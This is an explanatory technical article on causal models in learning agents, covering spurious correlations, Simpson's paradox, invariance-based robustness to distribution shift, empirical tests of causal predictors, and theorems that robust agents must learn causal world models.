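# Causal models in learning agents: protection against spurious correlations, and how learned causal structure goes wrong

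## What is a causal model, and what makes a correlation spurious?

A causal model describes which variables in a system change which others, and by what rule. A purely statistical model describes only how the variables vary together. Machine-learning researchers have adopted causal models because systems that learn from data pick up almost any pattern that helps them predict, and many of those patterns disappear when conditions change. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) write in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* that causal models make decision-making systems interpretable, able to learn from less data and robust to change, but that misleading correlations can make the causal model itself wrong.

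An agent is a decision-making system that observes its environment and chooses actions to reach a goal or to gain reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. The rule by which the agent turns observations into actions is its policy. A policy may involve chance. For example, the agent might turn left seven times out of ten in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. Since actions change the environment, an agent needs to predict what will happen if it takes a given action, which is often different from predicting what will happen next.

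### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A directly changes B. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes. The graph and the mechanisms together make up the causal model. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write a mechanism as an assignment, X<sub>i</sub> := f<sub>i</sub>(PA<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>), where PA<sub>i</sub> is the set of direct causes (the "parents") of X<sub>i</sub> and U<sub>i</sub> represents random influences from outside the graph. The sign := marks a one-way relation, so the assignment can't be rearranged to solve for a cause as an ordinary equation could be.

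If the arrows form no loops and the random influences are independent of one another, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

An intervention sets a variable, or changes its mechanism, from outside. The notation do(X = x), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone fixes X at the value x. Once that happens, the usual causes of X no longer have any influence on it, so the arrows into X disappear from the graph. All the other mechanisms carry on as before. In the product, the factor for X drops out and the rest stay, which gives the truncated factorisation formula:

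$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(X_j = x)) = \prod_{i \neq j} P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

for combinations in which X<sub>j</sub> equals x, and zero for all others.

A medical example with three variables shows how much can hang on that missing factor. Doctors treated 700 patients for kidney stones, half of them by open surgery and half by a newer, less invasive procedure. *Causal Confirmation Measures* tabulates the success rates:

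| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% of 87 | 73% of 263 | 78% of 350 |
| Newer procedure | 87% of 270 | 69% of 80 | 83% of 350 |

Open surgery did better than a newer procedure on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors tended to give the newer procedure to patients with smaller stones, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* points out, and smaller stones are easier to treat. Stone size also matters more than the choice of treatment. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reports success rates of 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones, a gap of 16 points, while the two treatments differ by 5 points.

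The causal graph has arrows from stone size S to treatment X, from S to success Y, and from X to Y. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. A confounder makes those variables correlated even when neither influences the other. When one does influence the other, as here, the confounder can distort the apparent effect and even reverse it.

Now compare two quantities. P(Y | X = x) is the success rate among patients who happened to receive treatment x. It averages over stone sizes as they occur in that group:

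$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

Of the patients who had the newer procedure, 77% had small stones, so the sum is 0.77 × 0.87 + 0.23 × 0.69 = 0.83. Only 25% of the patients who had open surgery had small stones, so the sum is 0.25 × 0.93 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 0.78.

P(Y | do(X = x)) is the success rate that would follow if the hospital gave treatment x to everybody. Truncated factorisation removes the factor for how doctors choose, P(x | s), and leaves

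$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

The weights are now the shares of stone sizes among all 700 patients, 51% small and 49% large. The success rate is 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 = 0.78 for the newer procedure and 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 = 0.83 for open surgery. The raw success rates were the other way around. The whole difference comes from replacing P(s | x) with P(s). A patient who had the newer procedure is more likely to have had a small stone, but giving a patient the procedure does not change the stone's size. An agent that chose treatments by their raw success rates would always choose the worse one.

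The correction is reliable only if the causal graph is right. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare the kidney stone data with Covid-19 figures from early 2020, in which the share of confirmed cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group but higher in Italy overall. Both datasets have the same kind of reversal. But a country's demography helps determine how old its patients are, so age lies on the path from country to death and is not a common cause of the two. The uncorrected totals therefore give the total effect of country on the death rate, provided there is no hidden confounder. Whether to correct can't be determined from the two tables alone, because it depends on the direction of the arrows in the graph.

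### Where non-causal associations come from

A spurious correlation is a statistical association that helps prediction in the data but does not reflect the causal relation that someone reads into it. Volodin and colleagues give the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone who hears it can learn to predict the sunrise accurately from the crowing, but if that person moves out of earshot of any rooster, the Sun still rises. It is reasonable to use the rooster as an alarm clock, but wrong to expect that silencing it would prevent the sunrise, or that the Sun won't rise on a morning without crowing.

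Such associations arise in three main ways.

Two variables can be correlated because they share a common cause. Across Europe, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate reasonably well, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) suggest that economic development might drive both. Similarly, the Earth's rotation causes both the rooster's crowing and the sunrise.

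**Reversed cause and effect.** The pressure gauge on an espresso machine predicts the boiler pressure well because the pressure moves the needle. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Machine Learning* that breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure. If X is the reading and Y is the pressure, then P(y | do(x)) = P(y), although P(y | x) depends heavily on x.

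**Selection on a common effect.** Suppose that half of all people have talent and half have good looks, independently of each other, and that anyone with at least one of the two becomes famous. In the whole population, talent and looks are uncorrelated. Among the famous, half of the talented people are good-looking, but all of the untalented people are, because otherwise they would not be famous. Someone who studied only famous people would therefore find a negative correlation between talent and looks, even though neither affects the other. Fame is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and selecting data by the value of a collider makes its causes correlated.

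A spurious correlation can also be a coincidence. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a small sample in which air quality seems to follow the phases of the Moon. A new sample removes that association. More data of the same kind will not remove the other three kinds of spurious correlation, so they are the greater danger to a system that learns from very large datasets.

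In machine learning, the word "spurious" has moved away from this statistical sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, wasn't one a human would have used, or could do harm. These criteria often agree with the causal definition, but not always. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the Moon, and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the strict sense. But it is also stable, and a tide forecast based on moonlight might work tolerably well.

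Some spurious correlations exist in the world, while others arise only from data collection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds tend to appear against water in the world, whereas a signature that appears mainly on pictures of one group is an accident of the dataset. The survey uses "shortcut" only for a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, not for the correlation's presence in the data.

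### Distribution shift as a change of mechanism

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trains in and those it acts in. Causal models can describe such shifts. Schölkopf and colleagues regard any real-world distribution as a product of mechanisms, so that a change in the distribution must come from a change in at least one of them.

If a second hospital had the same mix of patients but its doctors assigned the kidney-stone treatments by tossing a coin, only the factor P(x | s) would differ. Stones would be as large as before and respond to treatment in the same way. But the raw success rates would be about 78% for the newer procedure and 83% for open surgery, the opposite of the original ranking. A program that had learned from the first hospital to associate the newer procedure with success would therefore predict badly at the second. In *Robust Agents Learn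 Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) call a change like the coin toss a soft intervention. It replaces one mechanism with another, whereas do(X = x) would fix the variable at a single value. Their examples of such shifts include moving the objects in an image, adding noise to an agent's inputs, and changing how an environment responds to actions.

The description covers a great deal when the set of variables is fixed, since Richens and Everitt note that random mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution over those variables. But they name two kinds of shift that it doesn't cover. The first is a change in which variables exist. If the hospital starts giving patients a new drug that softens stones before treatment, the old graph has no variable for the drug, and so no mechanism to replace. A modeller could redraw the graph afterwards and treat the drug as a variable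 whose dose had always been zero, but that doesn't help an agent whose model was complete before the drug appeared. The second is a change in selection. If the hospital begins to keep records only of patients who come back for a check-up, every mechanism in the graph stays the same, but the associations in the records can change, for the same reason that talent and looks seemed opposed among celebrities.

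### Good predictions and right arrows

A model can predict very well even when its causal arrows are wrong. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with some trait of an organism. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Measuring either gene's activity would help predict the trait. Switching off gene A would weaken the trait, but switching off gene B would not change it.

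Different causal models can fit the same observations equally well, so choosing between them takes experiments or assumptions that go beyond the data. Suppose rain makes pavements wet, and wet pavements make people fall. A graph with both arrows reversed, in which falls wet the pavement and wet pavements cause rain, is clearly wrong. Yet both graphs imply the same statistical independence, because in each one, once we know whether the pavement is wet, rain and falls give no further information about each other. With suitable probabilities, the reversed graph therefore matches passive observations as well as the correct one.

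Training for accuracy does not push a system towards the right arrows either. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, in regression with very many input variables, relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on new data of the same kind as the training data. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance a feature and not a bug, because ignoring a helpful association would be wasteful when nothing in the model's training counts against it.

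Getting the arrows right lets a model answer more kinds of questions. A statistical model can predict as long as conditions stay the same. A causal graph with its probabilities can also predict the results of interventions. A model that specifies each mechanism as an assignment, including random influences, can also answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient whose open surgery failed would have recovered after the newer procedure.

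Correct arrows do not guarantee good predictions either, because the mechanisms attached to them may be badly estimated. On an ordinary morning, someone who listens for the rooster may well predict sunrise better than an astronomer with a poor measurement of the Sun's position. Volodin and colleagues therefore judge their method by how much of the correct graph it recovers, not by how much reward the agent gets.

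## Why should a causal model keep working when conditions change?

While conditions stay the same, a model with the wrong arrows can predict as well as a model with the right ones. The case for causal models rests on how well they predict after a distribution shift. Its central idea is that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other parts of the system change. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this idea to work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

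### From separate mechanisms to stable predictions

A system may learn to predict a variable Y from data gathered in some environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and then have to predict Y in a new one. The invariance argument assumes that mechanisms are separate, so that an intervention can replace one without altering the others. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives the intuition that a mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what goes into it. For example, a kettle heats water by the same physics whether the water starts warm or cold.

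Researchers often add that a change of environment alters only a few mechanisms. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) cites several works that model shifts in this way. When the second hospital in the kidney-stone example assigned treatments by tossing a coin, only one of the three factors changed.

If Y's own mechanism is not among those that change, then in every environment e

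$$P^e(y \mid pa_Y) = P(y \mid pa_Y)$$

Y equals f<sub>Y</sub>(PA<sub>Y</sub>, U<sub>Y</sub>), where PA<sub>Y</sub> are the direct causes of Y and U<sub>Y</sub> is a random influence independent of them. Once we know the values of the direct causes, only U<sub>Y</sub> can still vary, and both its distribution and the rule f<sub>Y</sub> are the same in all conditions. A predictor built on the direct causes therefore stays correct however much the rest of the system changes. A predictor that also uses an effect of Y can fail when the mechanism behind that effect changes. This proof does not require the assumption that shifts alter few mechanisms, but that assumption makes it more plausible that Y's own mechanism is unchanged.

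### Worst-case protection and what it costs

A predictor can stay correct without being the most accurate one available. The formal guarantee concerns the worst case. Consider every distribution Q that interventions on the variables other than Y could produce, at any strength, and choose the predictor f whose largest mean squared error over all of them is as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right]$$

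Statisticians call a predictor minimax if it has the smallest worst-case error across the conditions considered. In a linear system with no hidden confounders, this is the causal predictor, which predicts Y by applying Y's own mechanism to its direct causes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) add in *Anchor regression* that the same predictor usually does worse than ordinary least-squares regression under the training distribution, sometimes by a lot.

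In an example with three variables, X<sub>1</sub> has variance 1, Y equals X<sub>1</sub> plus noise of variance 1, and X<sub>2</sub> equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. X<sub>1</sub> therefore causes Y, and Y causes X<sub>2</sub>. Regressing Y on both other variables gives each a weight of one half, because each differs from Y by noise of the same variance. The regression's error is half the noise in Y minus half the noise in X<sub>2</sub>, so its mean squared error is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The causal predictor, Y = X<sub>1</sub>, ignores X<sub>2</sub> and has a mean squared error of 1.

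Now let X<sub>2</sub> become independent noise of variance 100, as if a sensor had come loose. The regression still gives it a weight of one half, so its error rises to 0.25 + 1 + 25 = 26.25, while the causal predictor's error is still 1. With any nonzero weight on X<sub>2</sub>, the error grows without limit as the noise variance increases. Keeping the worst case finite therefore requires giving X<sub>2</sub> no weight, and the best predictor from X<sub>1</sub> alone is X<sub>1</sub> itself.

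Milder changes favour the regression. If X<sub>2</sub> still measures Y and only its noise variance grows, to s², the regression's error is (1 + s²)/4. This stays below the causal predictor's error of 1 until the noise variance has tripled to 3. The table gives both predictors' errors after each change, without retraining.

| Change after training | Regression on X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> | Causal predictor |
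|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of X<sub>1</sub> rises to 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise in X<sub>2</sub> rises to variance 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in X<sub>2</sub> rises to variance 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| X<sub>2</sub> becomes independent noise of variance 100 | 26.25 | 1 |
| Y becomes −X<sub>1</sub> plus noise | 1.5 | 5 |

The causal predictor protects against the worst case but is less accurate under ordinary conditions, so whether it is the better choice depends on how far conditions might move. Someone who knows the limits can do better than either predictor in the table. If the noise in X<sub>2</sub> will never exceed a variance of 9, a predictor with weight 0.9 on X<sub>1</sub> and 0.1 on X<sub>2</sub> has an error of 0.82 under the original conditions and 0.90 at worst. Its error stays below the causal predictor's until the variance reaches 19.

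Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) proved in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that a predictor tuned to a particular set of interventions has a worst-case error no larger than the causal predictor's on that set, but can do worse when an intervention falls outside it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues think that arbitrarily large disturbances are rare in practice. Their training method, anchor regression, allows compromises between ordinary regression and the full protection of a causal predictor.

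The causal predictor can also do better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a similar system in which the strength of Y's influence on its effect varied randomly between environments. When the strength averaged zero, the causal predictor's average error was no higher than that of a regression on the pooled data. When the average was not zero, the causal predictor did better only if the strength varied widely enough.

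### Where the guarantee stops

In the last row of the table, Y's own mechanism changes, which breaks the main condition. The causal predictor now has the wrong sign and an error of 5. The regression also has a wrong weight on X<sub>1</sub>, but its error is only 1.5 because it also uses X<sub>2</sub>, which still depends on Y. An effect of Y is most useful for prediction when Y's mechanism changes, which the invariance argument assumes does not happen.

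Hidden confounders cause a different problem. Suppose an unmeasured variable H raises both X<sub>1</sub> and Y, so that X<sub>1</sub> = H + noise and Y = X<sub>1</sub> + H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X<sub>1</sub> by one unit raises Y by one unit, but a regression of Y on X<sub>1</sub>, its only measured cause, gives a coefficient of 1.5 because a high X<sub>1</sub> is a sign of a high H. If someone then sets X<sub>1</sub> from outside, it no longer indicates H, and the coefficient is too large. Using only direct causes therefore doesn't protect a model if some of them are missing from the data.

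The true coefficient of 1 would still be safe. Christiansen and colleagues proved that, even with hidden confounders, the causal function is minimax (it has the smallest worst-case error) if the possible interventions include one that cuts the link between the inputs and the confounder. In linear systems with additive shifts, the causal coefficients also keep the same average error as long as nothing intervenes on Y, according to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023). But a learner can't find those coefficients by ordinary regression on confounded data.

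New conditions may also take the inputs outside the range of the training data. Two functions can agree at every point the learner has seen and differ beyond that range, so Christiansen and colleagues need a further assumption about how the function extrapolates, for example that it continues in a straight line. Nobody can check in advance that the mechanism of Y will be the same in an environment without data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test for invariance across the training environments, but they have to assume that it extends to the new one, and they doubt that anyone can say anything useful about unseen environments without such an assumption.

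### What happens on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how often real shifts meet these conditions, using 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was naturally divided into domains, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in others. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the input variables by their relation to the target. For diabetes diagnosis, they counted sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. Obesity and diet were only arguably causes, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh.

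The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every available variable had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. In all five tasks that included plausible effects of the target, adding those variables to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

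The causal models did poorly partly because they had few variables to use. For the task of predicting hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt were confident that five of the 7,491 variables were causes. In seven tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common answer. But the larger sets of arguable causes did not beat the full set either, nor did special causal training methods in the eight tasks that allowed them. Algorithms that try to find causes in the data rarely returned any, and one of them listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of variables for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task about whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain improved there when the model was not given the skill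 the question tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, but they do not think they have refuted the theory. They compare the result with experience in social science, where smaller classes improved teaching a good deal in Tennessee and much less in California. They also point out that if a new domain contains the same kinds of cases and only the proportions differ, the best predictor that uses all the variables is the same in both domains.

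*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) is a direct reply. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps and measured how much each variable's relation to the target had changed between domains. The relation had changed most for many of the supposed causes, including race and place of birth in the prediction of income, and had hardly changed for many of the other variables. If the direct causes were complete and correctly identified, and the target's mechanism had stayed the same, their relation to the target should not have changed. Machlanski and colleagues suspect mislabelled causes or hidden confounders. When they reversed the relation between the target and its non-causal predictors in simulated data, the causal model performed best.

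The simulation confirms the theory's prediction about a reversal, but it can't show that reversals are common. The reply and the original study largely agree on the main point, which is that the variables experts would call causes did not have a stable relation to the target in these datasets. This makes it less likely that simply choosing causal variables from a list will make a model robust. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which reuses six of the tasks, also reports a trade-off between finding causes and predicting accurately.

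Average benchmark scores can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In many benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on new data, which researchers often take as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern can come from averaging over very different test examples, and they identified coherent groups of examples within the same benchmarks for which it does not hold.

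Causal knowledge has helped most where a strong association reverses or disappears. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated patients whose risk of lung cancer depended on smoking and diet. Lung volume was a collider, so including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Models that used lung volume did better on data like the training data, but models limited to smoking and diet did better in a simulated randomised trial, where the old correlations no longer held.

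Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar contrast with images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits colours that were correlated with the label, then changed that correlation in the test. Standard training reached 30.9% accuracy, and training with a constraint derived from the causal graph reached 70.4%. When they instead rotated the digits by angles unrelated to the label, the constraint barely helped, with accuracy of 61.9% without it and 62.4% with it. With both changes at once, accuracy was 25.2% without the constraint and 54.1% with it, only a little above guessing.

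The constraint can require the model's internal representation to be independent of colour either overall or among images with the same label. The right choice depends on whether the label causes the colour, shares a cause with it, or became correlated with it through selection. Kaur and colleagues proved that no single constraint works for every kind of shift, and found that using the wrong one lowered accuracy.

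Two other studies are consistent with this pattern. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods designed for new domains, not all of them causal, on medical data with artificial spurious correlations, and found that they clearly beat standard training only when the correlation was extreme. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested a method that uses constraints from a causal graph. The method roughly matched its competitors on average over domains and beat them all in the worst domain, as one would expect from a minimax argument.

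### Planning when the shift is unknown

A predictor built on direct causes is protected when conditions change because it leaves out all other inputs. An agent with a model of the whole system can also work out which mechanism has changed and keep using the others.

Even a rough idea of what might change helps make a policy robust. A common approach is to prepare the policy for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, but these distributions include impossible cases, such as patients with negative ages, and preparing for them makes the policy too cautious. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, instead start from a causal graph and give each uncertain mechanism a range of plausible forms, for example by fitting it separately to data from different cities. This gave more accurate estimates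 of a policy's worst-case performance than the distance-based methods did, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely. The method assumes that the direct causes of every uncertain variable are known.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. In a causal POMDP, the state consists of several variables, each with its own mechanism, and a shift is an intervention that changes some of these mechanisms.

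Their example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a temperate city and now has to work somewhere else. Suppose its wheels used to slip on 10% of moves, and on ice they would slip on 60%. The shift to ice replaces the mechanism for slipping and leaves those for the battery and the street layout alone. If the rover knows that it is on ice, it can put in the new mechanism and plan as usual. If it doesn't know, it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the state s and the shift σ. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

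$$b_{\text{new}}(s', \sigma) \;\propto\; O(s', o') \sum_s T_\sigma(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s, \sigma)$$

Here T<sub>σ</sub>(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ under the shift σ. It is a product with one factor for each state variable's mechanism. O is 1 if s′ fits the observation and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to states and shifts together. If the rover initially assigns equal probability to ice and dry ground and can observe its own slips, one slip raises the probability of ice to 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and a second raises it to 97%. It can then slow down without relearning the map.

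Uncertainty about how an environment works can make planning much harder. Standard POMDP algorithms rely on the expected reward of any fixed plan being a linear function of the belief, because it is an average over possible states weighted by the belief. The value of the best plan for each belief is the highest of these linear functions, and the algorithms only need to store a finite list of them. Some forms of uncertainty remove this linearity. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that it still holds when the unknown shift is an intervention from a given set and the agent plans a finite number of steps ahead. The same algorithms therefore still apply, although the belief now has to cover every combination of state and shift.

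The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes the agent already knows a good deal. The agent needs a set of candidate shifts, and it can't always tell them apart from observations. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads three times in four. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The tosses look the same either way, but a coin that had always landed heads would be unaffected by the first change and become fair under the second. The agent also needs the right causal graph. If the rover's graph has no arrow from the condition of its tyres to slipping, it will attribute slips caused by worn tyres to ice.

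## Does a robust agent have to learn a causal model?

The rover could plan on ice because it already had a causal model. Richens and Everitt proved that, for one class of decision tasks, any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design and training. An agent can't do as well on these tasks just by relying on habits that happen to work in many conditions. The result also applies to large neural networks, which adapt to a wide range of tasks without being given a causal graph. If one does well on these decision tasks under enough shifts, it must have learned a causal model in training.

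The "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, doesn't prove the similar claim that people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. As Richens and Everitt point out, it shows only that some best possible controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would fit that description without modelling anything.

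### The decision task

Richens and Everitt describe a task with an influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two special variables, a decision D and a utility U. The agent chooses D to make U, a score much like reward, as high as possible on average. Arrows into D come from whatever the agent observes before it chooses. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller. Two diseases, X and Y, affect how well the drug works. The doctor can't observe either one, and one may cause the other. The utility is the relief from the drug minus its cost, so the diagram has arrows from X, Y and D to U, and possibly an arrow between X and Y.

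The theorems cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't influence the environment variables that affect the utility. The painkiller example meets this condition because the painkiller doesn't change who has which disease. Classification also meets it, because labelling a picture doesn't change the picture. The theorems exclude most robotics and reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change variables that affect the utility.

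The shifts are local interventions, which replace each value v of a variable with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. A local intervention might set the variable to a constant, add 3 to it, or swap yes and no. For example, a cure for disease X sets X to "absent" in every patient. Richens and Everitt avoid more general changes because some of these are possible only with particular causal graphs. If Y already causes X, making Y depend on X would create a loop. They do allow mixtures, which apply each of several interventions with a given probability. For example, a treatment might cure a random 60% of patients.

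Regret measures how far an agent with policy π falls short of the optimal policy π* for the same conditions:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Finally, Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best under all distributions, since an agent with such a policy could ignore its environment.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns agents with no regret. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. This includes variables the agent never observes, such as the two diseases.

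Theorem 2 allows the agent to make mistakes. If its regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in each of the model's probabilities grows at most linearly with δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effects are too weak to detect at that level of regret.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model that includes all common causes can work out the optimal policy for any change of mechanism, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly off, the regret is at most proportional to the error. For these tasks, then, an agent can do well under all the shifts if and only if it has an accurate causal model.

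The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuition for this. To control the utility whatever happens, an agent must know how the direct causes of the utility affect it. Those causes can also change, so the agent must know what affects them, and so on back through the causal graph.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof shows how an observer who knows the utility function could extract the model. The observer proposes mixtures of interventions and looks for the one at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan) gives a numerical example of the calculation.

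Suppose a valve is either shut or open, and a tank is either empty or full. The agent guesses the state of the tank and gets a utility of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It sees neither the valve nor the tank, but it knows which interventions are in force. The tank is empty 70% of the time when the valve is shut and 10% of the time when the valve is open. The agent acts on these probabilities, and the observer wants to learn them.

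If the observer proposes shutting the valve, the agent guesses "empty". This only shows that a shut valve leaves the tank empty more than half the time. The observer therefore proposes a mixture. With probability q someone shuts the valve, and with probability 1 − q someone fills the tank instead. The expected utility of each guess is now

$$\text{"empty"}: \; 0.7q \qquad\qquad \text{"full"}: \; 0.3q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.7q$$

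The two are equal at q = 5/7. The agent guesses "full" below that value and "empty" above it. If an observer who doesn't know the probability of 0.7 calls it p, the same calculation puts the switch at q = 1/(2p), so a switch at 5/7 means that p = 0.7. To locate the switch, Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws many random values of q and records how often the agent gives each answer.

The observer then repeats the procedure with the valve open, this time mixing in an intervention that empties the tank. The switch comes at q = 5/9, so the tank is full with probability 0.9 and empty with probability 0.1. Since the probability of an empty tank depends on where someone sets the valve, there must be an arrow from valve to tank. If the tank had controlled the valve instead, setting the valve would not have affected the tank, and both calculations would have given the same probability. In larger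 graphs, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, holding other variables fixed.

Regret makes the observer's estimate of p less precise. An agent that may lose up to 0.05 can switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the estimate could fall between 0.67 and 0.74. That is precise enough to tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.1, and so to detect the arrow, but it would not be if opening the valve only lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.68.

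Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within its permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift, the method correctly identified which variable was the cause in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

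The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose a classifier learns from labelled examples in which the label causes the features. In general, even unlimited examples are not enough to infer the direction of causation. But if a training method could turn those examples into a classifier with low regret under every local intervention, we could infer the direction from the classifier's decisions, and therefore from the examples. So no method can guarantee this robustness from such data without further assumptions.

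### How demanding the assumptions are

These theorems assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this does not weaken their result, because a known shift is easier to handle than an unknown one. An agent that does well without this information could do as well with it by ignoring it, so the harder task requires everything the easier one does.

But without the information, low regret may be impossible. If someone fills or empties the tank without any sign of which, the guessing agent can do no better than toss a coin, with a regret of 0.5 in both cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose planning with a belief over possible shifts, but this helps only if the agent's observations carry some information about the shift.

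The agent must also do well under a very large set of shifts: every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and every mixture of those interventions. A real system in a complicated environment seems unlikely to meet this standard. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may know less. If the guessing agent only had to deal with a valve stuck open or stuck shut, we could tell from its guesses that the valve matters, but not whether a shut valve leaves the tank empty 70% or 95% of the time. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though they don't prove how much.

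The phrase "almost all tasks" excludes finely tuned exceptions. For example, X might change how widely Y varies without changing its average. If only the average of Y affects the expected utility, then changing X never changes the best decision, and no policy can reveal the arrow from X to Y. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the task's probabilities and utilities are drawn from a smooth distribution. Near-coincidences matter more in practice, because an agent with some regret can overlook an arrow that barely affects its utility.

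### Agents that change their environment

The restriction to decisions without side effects excludes most of what people call agents. For instance, a sprinkler controller designed to keep the grass wet affects whether the grass is wet. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in such cases too. They use "mediation" to mean an agent's influence on its utility through the environment.

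The extraction again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. In the example from which the valve and tank numbers were taken, the agent's decision also influences the variable that stands for the valve. This doesn't change the calculation, because an observer who fixes the valve from outside removes that influence.

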